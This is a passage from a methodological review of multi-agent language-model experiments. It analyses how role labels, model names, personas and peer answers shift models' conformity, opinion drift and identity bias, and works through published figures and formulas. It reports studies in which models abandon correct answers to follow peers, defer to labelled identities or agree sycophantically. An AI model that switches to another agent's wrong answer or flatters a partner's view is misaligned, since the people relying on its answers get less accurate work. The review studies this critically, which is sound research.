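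Luo and Laban changed the labels on the messages instead, keeping the words and their order the same. In their baseline, the model playing a client received the history in a standard format with role labels. In the alternative, the software marked each earlier message as the model's own or its partner's. Across nine pairings of three models, human readers found role confusion in 9 to 82% of the baseline conversations they checked, and in none with the new labels. Someone who had seen only the baseline could have reported that models have a strong tendency to lose their identity.

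The models still differed in how badly they handled the poor format. The rate was 82% for two copies of GPT-4o-mini and 19% for two copies of Qwen-Plus. This is another interaction, this time between model and format, and a study that used only the better labels would not show it.

Which model played which role also made a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the client and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the adviser, the baseline rate was 63%. With the roles swapped, it was 12%. In Maiti and colleagues' experiment, Mistral always wrote first, so its influence can't be separated from the effect of speaking first. Ko and Geiping list only one pair, Grok and Qwen, in both orders. The contraction was 9.0% in one order and 11.7% in the other, so if the names are listed in speaking order, that order mattered little for this pair.

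### Failed calls

When a model returns an error, an empty message or an incomplete answer, the tester has to decide what to do with it. El Kandoussi made the errors part of the experiment. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants, drops conversations with unrecoverable errors from its overall scores. Fradkin and colleagues kept 12 empty answers in one dataset and scored them zero for accuracy, but in their crossed experiment they dropped any prompt for which a model gave no usable answer.

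Dropping failed runs can bias the results unless failures occur at random. In a conversation they may not, because long and repetitive exchanges are the most likely to exceed a length limit. For example, if 50 of 100 runs end in a loop and 30 of those fail because the text grew too long, a tester who drops the failed runs will find 20 loops in 70 runs, or 29% instead of 50%. If testers reported the number of failures for each model and opening, readers would at least know that the rate could be biased.

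Cut-off messages are harder to spot than errors. Fradkin and colleagues found that a limit of 1,500 tokens cut off about one answer in five, and they regenerated most of those with a higher limit. In a conversation, the cut-off message goes to the next speaker, and the rest of the conversation responds to it.

### Messages, runs and openings

Counting messages as if they were independent runs exaggerates the evidence. By how much depends on how alike the messages in a run are. Let *N* be the number of messages, *k* the number per run, and *ρ* the share of the variance that lies between runs. The messages are then worth about

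*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. El Kandoussi's 13,786 messages, about 66 per run, would be worth about 1,800 if *ρ* were 0.1, and about 400 if it were 0.5. If all the messages in a run were alike, they would be worth 208, the number of runs. Averaging each run first and then comparing the runs avoids having to estimate *ρ* at all.

Runs can also fail to be independent. Luo and Laban measured how far a model drifts from its assigned character by generating three conversations for each of 50 personas, all at temperature 0. Small technical variations can still change the text at this setting, but three such conversations are likely to be much more alike than three sampled normally, so the 150 conversations may contain little more information than 50.

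The correct unit therefore depends on the claim. A tester can count runs to say how often Opus 4.1 reaches the bliss state after one particular opening. The tester has to count openings instead if the claim is about open-ended conversation in general, and 200 runs from a single opening are then a sample of one.

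## What changes when models are told who they are talking to

Names are one of the easiest parts of a set-up to vary, because a tester can replace a name without changing the rest of the prompt. If a model adopts its partner's position, the cause may be the partner's argument or the name shown above it. Testers can distinguish these causes by changing one identity cue at a time, but most published tests change several at once.

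### Kinds of identity cue

| Cue | What the model sees | What changing only this cue isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Self or peer label | "Your last answer" or "another agent's answer" | The effect of treating a text as one's own |
| Neutral name | Agent-C | Being able to tell speakers apart and address them |
| Real model name | Llama 4 Maverick | Everything the model associates with that name |
| Developer | "A model from Meta" | The reputation of a company, or a preference for one's own |
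| Stated size | "120B", for 120 billion parameters | Deference to a model presented as larger |
| Persona | "A doctor" | The authority of a role |
| Writing style | Favourite phrases, headings, tone | Recognition without any label |

Each cue can describe the model or its partner, and can be true or false. The effect of a persona is especially hard to isolate, because a model told to act as a doctor also writes differently. To separate the role from the text, a tester would have to label the same message once as a doctor's and once as a programmer's.

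### "Your opinion" and "other agents' opinions"

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied the effect of telling a model which answer is its own and which is a peer's. In their basic test, five copies of a model answer a question. Each copy then reads its own answer and that of one peer, and answers again. The test counts only cases in which the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the model switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two needn't add up to 1, because the model can also switch to a third answer, as Llama 8B did in about 40% of cases on school mathematics problems.

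To explain these rates, Choi, Zhu and Li represent a model's state as an amount of belief in each possible answer. The model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total belief. Reading the two earlier answers adds a weight *w*ₛ to the model's own answer and a weight *w*ₚ to the peer's. If *b*ₛ and *b*ₚ are the beliefs in those answers beforehand, and *T* is the total belief afterwards, then

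conformity = (*b*ₚ + *w*ₚ) / *T*

obstinacy = (*b*ₛ + *w*ₛ) / *T*

and the gap between them is

conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*ₚ − *b*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *T*

The first bracket is the belief difference, or how much more plausible the model already found the peer's answer than its own. The second is the identity bias, which depends only on whose answer it was. Removing the labels should make the weights equal, so the second bracket disappears. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. It is positive if the labels push the model towards the peer's answer and negative if they push it towards its own.

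Suppose a model starts with a belief of 3 in its own answer, 2 in the peer's and 1 in everything else, and gives a weight of 1 to itself and 2 to the peer. These add up to 9. Conformity is (2 + 2)/9 and obstinacy is (3 + 1)/9, so the gap, conformity minus obstinacy, is zero. A tester who looked only at this gap would conclude that the model treats both sources alike. With equal weights of 1.5, however, conformity is 3.5/9 and obstinacy is 4.5/9, which makes the gap −1/9. The coefficient is therefore 0 − (−1/9) = 1/9, which shows that the label cancelled out the model's preference for its own answer.

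The coefficient equals (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)/*T* only if removing the labels leaves the total weight *T* unchanged, as it does here. With two weights of 1 instead, the total would be 8 and the coefficient 1/8. Real data can show whether *T* changes, because in the belief model the share of third answers changes only if *T* does. For Llama 8B, that share stayed at 25% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but fell from 40% to 28% on school mathematics, so the simple formula doesn't hold everywhere.

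### What removing the labels did

The largest gap was for Qwen 2.5 32B on the professional medicine questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With labels, the model adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, a gap of 0.024. All four published rates are multiples of 0.008, which suggests about 125 disagreements. If so, the coefficient of 0.584 (the difference between the two gaps) has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 and is too large to be due to chance.

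The small gap without labels is unsurprising because the design alone makes its expected value zero, although Choi, Zhu and Li derive that value from their belief model. Both answers come from copies of one model, the prompt shows them in random order, and nothing marks which is whose. Over many cases, the new answer must therefore match each of them equally often, whatever the model does with them. Even a model that always chose the longer answer would show no gap on average.

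This matters for the smaller coefficients. On the same medical questions, Llama 8B had a gap of −0.157 without labels, where the expected value is zero. About half of its coefficient of 0.307 comes from this deviation, which must be due to chance or to some asymmetry in the test. For copies with one peer each, the gap with labels alone would be a less noisy measure. Both this gap and the coefficient are positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the two exceptions involve Mistral 7B.

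Removing the labels also changed other parts of the prompt. The standard prompt always puts the model's own answer first and the peer's second, then tells the model to "consider these agents' opinions" and give an updated response. That phrase most naturally refers to the peer's answer alone. In the anonymised prompt, it covers both answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that labels mattered much more than position, so the order is probably a minor problem, but the change in what the instruction refers to could account for part of the gap. A better control would keep the anonymised layout and add only the words "yours" and "another agent's", sometimes on the wrong answers.

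The labels affected which answers the models kept. Without them, Qwen 32B abandoned a correct medical answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one only 15% less often. Yet accuracy hardly changed in the three models for which Choi, Zhu and Li compare it. Switching answers can leave accuracy unchanged, because if two copies disagree and each adopts the other's answer, the group has as many right answers as before.

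The coefficient rose from the first round of revision to the second, which suggests that the effect can build over a conversation. It fell on all four question sets when Qwen 7B had four peers instead of one, although the main text mentions that the bias can compound as peers are added.

### Mixed groups that contain one model

Choi, Zhu and Li also report results for "heterogeneous" groups, which varied the personas rather than the models. Each group consisted of copies of one model with five personas: an assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer.

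| Model | Coefficient, identical copies | Coefficient, five personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.408 | 0.374 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.584 | 0.390 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.200 | 0.122 |

All three models had a lower coefficient with personas, but removing the labels still closed most of the gap. It is still unknown what happens between models from different developers.

Choi, Zhu and Li then asked whether anonymity stops models from deferring to an expert. When Qwen 7B disagreed with a doctor on a medical question, it adopted the doctor's answer 52% of the time with identity labels and 35% without. For the assistant's answer, the rates were 64% and 43%. Both fell by about a third, which they take as a sign that anonymity doesn't reduce deference to experts more than deference to other peers. The percentages match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant, so the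 samples may have been tiny. The standard prompt also introduces the peer's answer as an agent's opinion. If they used the same prompt here, the peer was never labelled as a doctor, so removing the labels removed no expert cue.

### Real names in a group chat

In 21 runs of the chat about the food delivery app, El Kandoussi used real model names in the two-line prompt instead of nicknames such as Agent-A. The average similarity between the models' behaviour profiles rose from 0.56 to 0.77 (*p* = 0.001). No single model became dominant. El Kandoussi recommends neutral names for anyone who wants a varied group.

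The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. A name such as GPT-OSS 120B includes the brand, model family and size, and El Kandoussi acknowledges that the design can't separate their effects. Each model also sees its own real name in the prompt, along with those of the others. Some of the increase may also come from the cosine measure, since technical detail rose in every profile.

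Names can also affect how reactions are counted. Messages about the failed eighth member rose from 0.6 to 2.4 per run when the models knew it as DeepSeek R1. The filter that removed false positives kept messages that mentioned DeepSeek specifically, so reactions may have been easier to recognise when they included the real name.

Several further conditions would narrow down the cause:

| Missing condition | What the group would see | What it would show |
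|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Real names, given to the wrong models | Whether a profile follows the name or the model |
| Invented names | Product-like names that no model knows | Whether any software name makes the chat more technical |
| Size alone | Agent-C (120B) | Whether stated size matters without a brand |
| Developer alone | Agent-C (Meta) | Whether the company matters without a model name |
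| Own name only | A real name for the reader, nicknames for the rest | Whether the effect comes from self-description |

If invented names also raised the similarity to about 0.77, the increase could not be due to knowledge of particular models. If Llama began to behave like Kimi once it was given Kimi's name, the models would be acting out what they associate with each name. The size condition should include false sizes, since a large model may write better messages, and its partners could be responding to those messages rather than to the stated size.

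*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Younwoo Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares real and neutral names more cleanly. One model explained a mathematics problem to another, which had to answer from the explanation alone. The explaining model was told either its partner's name or only that it was "another agent". Naming the partner raised accuracy by up to 10% for weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B, but made little difference for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, results were about the same with or without the name.

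So a partner's name can be useful information, and responding to it isn't always a bias. But the prompt asked for an explanation suited to the partner's "capabilities and characteristics", which most conversation tests don't do. The help may also have gone too far. In one example, o4-mini was supposed to withhold the final answer to a question about dice, but it wrote out the probability as 6/216 for Mistral. It left an unnamed partner to work out the numerator. Telling the explaining model that a strong solver was Mistral would show whether it adapts to the name alone.

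### Names given to the wrong models

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran the swapped condition, though in voting games rather than open conversation. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents contained models from three, four or five open-weight families, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In Leader Election, each agent votes every round and sends its vote and a short message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the group votes repeatedly on whom to remove. Agents gain nothing in either game by favouring their own family.

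For every pair of agents, the researchers counted how often the recipient's next vote matched the vote it had just received. They then had an algorithm find clusters of agents that agreed with one another, and compared those clusters with the families. Their score, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 if clusters and families are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. These are the results for nine agents, three from each family, with 50 runs per condition:

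| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No family | True family | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family | True family | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Wrong family | Family shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Wrong family | True family | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | Colour shown | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Colours mixed across families | Colour shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Colours mixed across families | True family | −0.03 | −0.05 |

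The clusters clearly followed the labels. Colours such as teal and coral also split the groups, somewhat less than family names did in Leader Election and more in Exclusion, so labels can have this effect without a brand's reputation. The true family also had some effect in Leader Election, where clusters were stronger when the label matched the model, for both family names and colours. This may be because copies of a model tend to make similar choices anyway.

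When labels gave the models' true family names, Leader Election also took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens. On GPQA questions, where the group submitted the elected leader's answer, groups with labels were right about 10% less often in relative terms.

These results don't explain El Kandoussi's. In the voting games, several agents shared each label, which made teams possible, whereas each member of the group chat had its own name. The two games also gave agents little else to base a vote on. The GPQA version did provide arguments and a correct answer, and the clusters still followed the labels, though less strongly than in Exclusion. Giving every agent a different colour would show whether the extra rounds come from shared labels or from having labels at all. Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test stated size on its own either.

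### Hiding names in one place or everywhere

Names can reach a model through several parts of a system. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) examines this in TRUST, a system that grades political statements. A fact-checking model sends its notes to three "advocates", one critical, one balanced and one charitable. Each scores the statement from −2 to +2 on its argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. If the advocates differ enough, each receives the scores and reasoning of the other two and may revise its own.

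The advocates could learn model names from the fact-checker's notes and from the other advocates' scores. Dietrich hid the names only in the exchange between advocates in the first experiment, and hid the fact-checker's name as well in the second. Each experiment also had a condition with all names visible. There were 30 statements, each run five times per condition. Three groups used a single model for all the advocates, and a fourth used Gemini as the critical advocate, GPT as the balanced one and Claude as the charitable one.

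For every revised score, Dietrich computes

signal = (new score − old score) × sign(peers' average − old score)

The sign is +1 if the peers' average was higher than the advocate's old score and −1 if it was lower. Cases where the two were equal are excluded. A positive signal means that the advocate moved toward its peers. The effect of the names is the average signal with names visible minus the average with names hidden. This difference corresponds to the coefficient of Choi, Zhu and Li, although Dietrich calls the average signal itself an Identity Bias Coefficient. The cues also differ, since TRUST hides model names but each advocate still knows which scores are its own.

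In one example, GPT scored the argument for a higher minimum wage at 0, and its peers gave −1 and 0, an average of −0.5. GPT then changed its score to −1, so the signal is (−1) × (−1) = +1. Yet GPT was half a point above its peers' average before the change and half a point below it afterwards. The formula measures how far the advocate moves in its peers' direction, even if it ends up no closer to them.

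Dietrich's main claim concerns the contribution of the fact-checker's name, calculated as the effect of hiding all names minus the effect of hiding only the advocates' names. This difference was positive in all three single-model groups and negative in the mixed group. Dietrich attributes the reversal to mixing models.

Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the average signals with all names visible in the first and second experiments, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ the averages with names hidden. The contribution is then

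(*V*₂ − *H*₂) − (*V*₁ − *H*₁) = (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + (*H*₁ − *H*₂)

The first bracket on the right compares two identical conditions. Only the second involves any change to the fact-checker's name.

| Group | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | Effect of hiding all names | Fact-checker's contribution, as reported | *H*₁ − *H*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.407 | 0.469 | 0.037 | 0.055 | −0.007 |
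| GPT-5.2 | 0.644 | 0.653 | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.391 | −0.031 | −0.034 | −0.071 |

Gemini's result for the same condition differed by 0.062 between the experiments, more than the 0.037 reported as the effect of hiding all names. The mixed group's result differed by 0.037, also more than the effect reported for that group. Comparing the two hidden conditions directly makes Gemini's contribution slightly negative, so the clear division between single-model and mixed groups disappears. Subtracting each experiment's own visible condition would be right if something had changed between the experiments, such as a model update, but it only adds noise if the shift was chance.

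Dietrich states that no difference reached two standard errors and calls the results directional estimates, but draws much firmer conclusions, including that hiding names in one place misleads testers because two opposite effects cancel out. Cancellation can't explain the near-zero results of the first experiment, because the fact-checker's name was visible in both conditions and its average effect therefore drops out of the comparison. The study also tested only one mixed group, with each model in a fixed role. The reversal of sign is at best a hypothesis for a larger experiment to test. The advice to check every place where a name can leak is still sound.

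### Does removing the name make a speaker anonymous?

A model might recognise its partner by style. Younwoo Choi and colleagues call the ability to identify and adapt to a conversation partner "interlocutor awareness". They showed models from five families one another's texts, including mathematical solutions, computer code, news summaries and moral judgements. Each model had to name the family that produced the text or answer "cannot identify".

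Models did best with their own family, and many recognised it more than 90% of the time. This may partly be a habit of guessing their own name. The main score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "GPT" guesses that are right) with recall *R* (the share of GPT texts that the reader identifies as GPT):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Two of the nine models tested were GPT models. If all nine contributed equally, a model that always answered "GPT" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, which gives an F1 of 0.36. On mathematical solutions, the GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. In a check with the answer options shuffled, they scored 0.36 for GPT and no more than 0.07 for any other family, which is close to what always answering "GPT" would produce. Claude models did better in the same check, scoring 0.41 for Claude, 0.38 for GPT and 0.20 for Mistral, which requires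 some ability to tell families apart.

Familiarity helps readers identify a model's family. They were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended and 14.9% of the time about newer ones, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five families. Finer details were harder to identify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the exact name of four other models 0 to 26% of the time, depending on the model. It put Claude 3.5 Haiku in the right one of four size classes 75% of the time, but was right at most 25% of the time for the three models from other developers. Style therefore doesn't convey the same information as a real model name, which also gives the version and often the size.

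Younwoo Choi and colleagues also let models chat for up to three turns without asking directly who the other was. Most got better at identifying their partners over the turns, though GPT and Claude models didn't consistently improve. Part of this result is measured by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Only pass@1 is relevant to a speaker in a single conversation, and it can be much lower than pass@10. For example, a model that is right in 4 of 20 conversations has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 96%.

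A model that can recognise a style may not act on it. These readers were explicitly told to look for clues, but models in ordinary conversation tests are not. Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability each agent's model assigned to other agents' messages. Messages from the same family were somewhat more predictable whatever label they carried, so a cue to the true family was present in every condition. But in those games, groups didn't split by family without labels, and with false labels they mostly followed the labels.

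Models may find it easier to identify their partners in long conversations. Three messages in spiral emoji are much stronger evidence of who wrote them than a vote and a short note. To find out how anonymous the speakers are, a tester could pause some runs and ask each model who its partner is, then discard the question and answer so that they don't influence the conversation.

### Pseudonyms for people and for models

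Researchers have long used pseudonyms to reduce bias among people. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Parisi and colleagues (2025) put 748 people into groups of four, which discussed how to survive at sea and elected a leader. Members saw each other's chosen names, avatars and pronouns in 88 groups, and animal pseudonyms such as Bear in the other 99. Each group was balanced between men and others, and the men did no better at the task than the others.

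The groups with visible identities elected a man 65% of the time, which is significantly more than half, while the groups with pseudonyms did so 55% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Qian and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms reduced the imbalance, but the 10-point difference between the conditions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evidence for this is weak.

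They then had small versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude play the participants. The models received each person's background and the transcript of the human discussion, then nominated and voted. They didn't talk to one another, so the results show how models judge speakers in a conversation, not how names change the conversation.

| Share of elected leaders who were men | Identities visible | Pseudonyms | Pseudonyms, no personas |
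|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | 73% | 52% |

Claude elected more men when identities were hidden, whereas people elected fewer. When identities were visible, Claude also chose better leaders than people did, while Gemini's choices were closer to people's. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude corrects for bias when it can see gender and stops when it can't. This is plausible, but the first two columns come from different human discussions, so the transcripts differ as well as the names.

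The last two columns make a fairer comparison because they use the same discussions. The other members have animal names in both, but the model has a persona of its own in only one. Without the persona, Claude's share of male leaders fell from 73% to 52%. A pseudonym hides a speaker's identity from the others, but the speaker still knows it, and that knowledge can affect what they write and whether they put themselves forward. Experiments with models therefore need to vary a speaker's own identity separately from the identities it is shown.

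### A sound identity experiment

The most important step is to vary the name and the model independently. Each model should appear under every name equally often, including its own. In an invented example, a tested model disagrees with a partner that is really model A or model B and appears under either name. The table gives the share of disagreements in which the tested model adopts the partner's answer.

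| Partner is really | Shown as A | Shown as B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 50% | 35% |

The name A adds 15 points whichever model is behind it, and actually being model A adds 10. A tester who used only true names would compare 60% with 35% and attribute the whole 25-point difference to the model itself. Runs with neutral names would show whether A's name helps or B's name hurts. The tester can also use invented names, or give only the model's size or only its developer, depending on which explanation is being tested.

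Testers should preferably begin with fixed text. They show the tested model the same partner message under each name, changing only the name, and record its replies. This measures the name's direct effect on a single reply. Live conversations then show whether the effect grows or fades over several turns, but in them the partner's later messages also differ.

To hide stylistic clues to the author, a separate model can rewrite every message before passing it on. Rewriting may also weaken an argument, so the model has to do it in all conditions. The tester should then check whether models can still identify the author more often than a reader who always gives the same answer.

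The coders' labels must not depend on the models' names. This is a risk when a label such as "leading" requires one agent to name another. The software can replace every name with a neutral placeholder before the coders see the transcript, which also keeps their views of Llama or Claude from affecting the results.

The TRUST figures show why at least one condition should run twice. The tester can include two identical conditions under different code numbers and mix all the conditions in random order, so that an update to a model affects them equally. The difference between the two identical conditions gives an idea of how large an effect can appear by chance.

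Finally, the number of runs has to suit the size of the effect. For a yes-or-no result near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% level requires about

*n* = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

runs for each name. A difference of 20 points takes about 100 runs per name and a difference of 10 points about 400, or 200 in each cell of the table. These runs should be spread over many opening messages, since a name may matter in a dispute about medicine and make no difference in one about school uniforms.

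## Telling influence between models from movement that would happen anyway

Suppose two models begin a discussion of school uniforms far apart and end it close together. One may have persuaded the other. Both may also have drifted towards a view that each would have reached with any partner, or they may sound alike only because both are writing about uniforms. If a model's answers are unstable, it may have switched to its partner's answer by chance. The transcript can look the same in all four cases, so the tester needs other runs to compare it with.

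| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ask the model again without a peer | How often its answer changes unaided |
| Show a peer's answer without the reasons | The effect of the peer's position alone |
| Take the partner's text from another conversation on the same topic | Resemblance that comes from the topic |
| Repeat self-play with new random seeds | The model's own drift, and how much it varies between runs |

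### Asking again with no peer

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made the first two comparisons on the same answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those questions had no second-round records, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 cases, one for each copy and question. In every case the copy answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer:

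- In the self-reflection call, it saw its own earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- In the stance-only call, it also saw the other four copies' answers.
- In the full-reasoning call, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

The copies changed their answer in 37% of cases on their own, 47% when shown their peers' answers, and 51% when also shown the peers' reasoning. On GPQA the figures were 39%, 46% and 51%. A tester who ran only the full debate would see about half the answers change and might attribute all of those changes to the peers.

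Hao and colleagues then sorted the cases by how a copy responded across the three calls.

| Category | Alone | With peers' answers | With reasoning too | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changes | Either | Either | 1,923 |
| Strict conformity | Stays | Changes to a peer's answer | Either | 960 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Stays | Stays | Changes to a peer's answer | 487 |
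| Stable | Stays | Stays | Stays | 1,687 |
| Other | – | – | – | 143 |

The strict-conformity rate is 960 out of the 3,277 cases that stayed the same in self-reflection, or 29.3%. Unlike the conformity rate of Choi, Zhu and Li, it leaves out answers that also changed without a peer.

The wording of the control also affects how many answers change. On GPQA, copies changed 8.8% of their answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Hao and colleagues used the word "reconsider" in all three calls of the main experiment, so that word can't explain the differences between them.

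### How much of the 29% is chance

A single call doesn't show that an answer is stable. Even at temperature 0, identical calls on GPQA gave different answers in 22% of comparisons. Hao and colleagues point out that their method may therefore miss some adoption, but it may also count chance changes as conformity.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many answers changed because of the peers. If the peers had no effect, the self-reflection and stance-only calls would be equivalent, and about as many answers would change only in one as only in the other. But 1,342 answers changed in both calls, 581 only in self-reflection, and 1,094 only in the stance-only call, where the peers' answers were visible, so the peers clearly had an effect. If all 581 changes were chance, a similar number of the 1,094 would be too, which leaves about 513, or 16% of the 3,277 stable cases. The true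 rate is probably higher, because some of the 581 answers must have stayed the same in the stance-only call because peers supported them. Several self-reflection calls per case would settle the question.

Requiring the new answer to match a peer's does little to rule out chance changes here. The peers are copies of the same model, so their answers are ones this model tends to give, and a chance change will often match one of them.

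Hao and colleagues got better evidence of influence by choosing the peers' answers themselves. They took 250 questions that a copy had first answered wrongly, kept that answer fixed, and varied how many of the four peers gave the right answer. The copy ended up right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Chance changes can't produce this increase, because only the peers' answers differed.

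Other models had very different baselines on MMLU-Pro. The last column follows from the published counts.

| Model | Questions with disagreement | Changed alone | Changed with peers' answers | Strict conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37% | 47% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 12% | – | 22% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74% | 48% | 39% |

Qwen has the highest strict-conformity rate, but it changed its answer much less often when it could see its peers' answers than when it could not. The rates in the last column alone do not show this. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers steadied an otherwise very unstable model.

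Influence in this sense can correct errors or introduce them. Of the 960 strict-conformity cases in GPT-4o, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In nearly half of the cases where a wrong answer was stable, no peer had the right one. When Hao and colleagues compared cases with equal peer support for the first answer, copies adopted a right answer more often than a wrong one (33% against 24%). The gains and losses cancelled out for the group as a whole. A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after self-reflection and after full reasoning alike, although full reasoning used 57% more tokens. In the cases where copies were most likely to switch, telling them not to do so merely because others disagreed reduced both corrections and errors, and did not detectably improve accuracy.

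### Answers without reasons, and reasons without content

In the 487 reasoning-only cases, a peer's answer had an effect only when its reasoning was included. These cases include 146 corrections and 166 new errors, so the reasoning misled about as often as it helped. The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompt contains the peers' reasoning but not the copy's own.

To find out which aspect of a peer's reasons influences a model, Hao and colleagues gave a model one peer with a wrong answer and varied the text accompanying the answer. The generic text in the third row contains no argument about the question. One version says that the option fits the question's overall direction and that nothing clearly excludes it.

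| What the peer's message contains | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Plus a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Plus generic text | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Plus plausible reasoning about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The percentages are the share of 500 cases in which the model gave the peer's wrong answer. All three models gave it more often after specific reasoning than after generic text. The specific reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer, but length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim and made DeepSeek less likely to follow the peer. The effect of generic text on GPT-4o isn't robust, since it added only 2 points to the effect of the bare answer in a second version of the experiment.

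These levels don't apply to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o had looked easy to mislead. The prompt also stated that GPT-4o's earlier answer had been the correct one, which was false in 247 of the 500 cases. In 193 of those, its real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer offered, so some of the adoption may have been a return to its own view. But this can't be the main reason for the adoption, because in the second version GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 8% of the time without a peer and 64% of the time with one.

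### Two speakers drifting to the same place

When two models move toward the same opinion in an open discussion, a serious alternative to influence is that both may have been drifting there anyway. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this drift from influence. They gave two copies of a model opinions between −2 and +2 on twelve statements, on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. The copies argued for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both for their opinion, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the discussion.

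In its simplest form, their model of a speaker with opinion *x* predicts a change of

*α*(*y* − *x*) + *β*(*b* − *x*)

where *y* is the partner's opinion and *b* is the opinion that the language model itself favours on this topic. The strength of the partner's influence is *α*, and the strength of the drift is *β*.

Suppose the speakers start at +2 and −2. If *α* is 0.25 and there is no drift, they move to +1 and −1. If there is no influence, *β* is 0.5 and the favoured opinion is +1, they move to +1.5 and −0.5. The distance between them halves from 4 to 2 in both cases, so convergence alone isn't enough to distinguish influence from drift. Other starting opinions can separate them. For example, a speaker at 0 whose partner is at −2 moves to −0.5 under influence and to +0.5 under drift. Brockers and colleagues therefore ran every combination of starting opinions 25 times.

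Their full model also includes a tendency to agree with any statement and an effect of the opening speaker's position, and every effect can fade over the rounds. In all six language models, drift towards a favoured opinion explained more of the movement than any other effect. That opinion was often close to the one the model gave without an assigned view. The partner's influence usually came second. It accounted for a larger share of the movement in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1, but these two changed their opinions least. Each pair consisted of two copies of the same model, so both were likely to drift towards the same opinion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) adds that researchers have to test several models under the same protocol before attributing such movement to the model rather than the set-up.

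Drift also complicates a well-known argument about whether models agree out of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found that agents didn't adopt every view they met. They were more likely to accept an opinion that was more agreeable relative to the framing of the discussion. They also didn't follow the "bounded confidence" rule from older opinion models, in which people listen only to views close to their own.

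This one-sided pattern counts against simple sycophancy, which should pull an agent equally towards agreement and disagreement. But an agent that ignores its peers and drifts towards agreement would produce the same pattern. It would seem to accept peers who agree with the statement more than it does, and to resist peers who agree less. Brockers and colleagues describe a design by Cau and colleagues in which one agent tries to persuade another about the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. The agents tended to agree with the statement even in its negated form, so some of their agreement did not depend on what the statement said, and perhaps not on the peer either.

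Cau and colleagues also found that fallacious arguments, especially fallacies of relevance and credibility, helped change opinions. Drift alone wouldn't explain this, because drift shouldn't depend on what the peer writes. The strongest test would be to compare replies to the same message with and without an added fallacy.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates a model's own opinion from its deference by having it talk with partners who agree, disagree or stay neutral. If the model reaches the same verdict with all three, the verdict is its own, and if the verdict changes to match the partner's position, the model is sycophantic.

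### Borrowing a partner from another conversation

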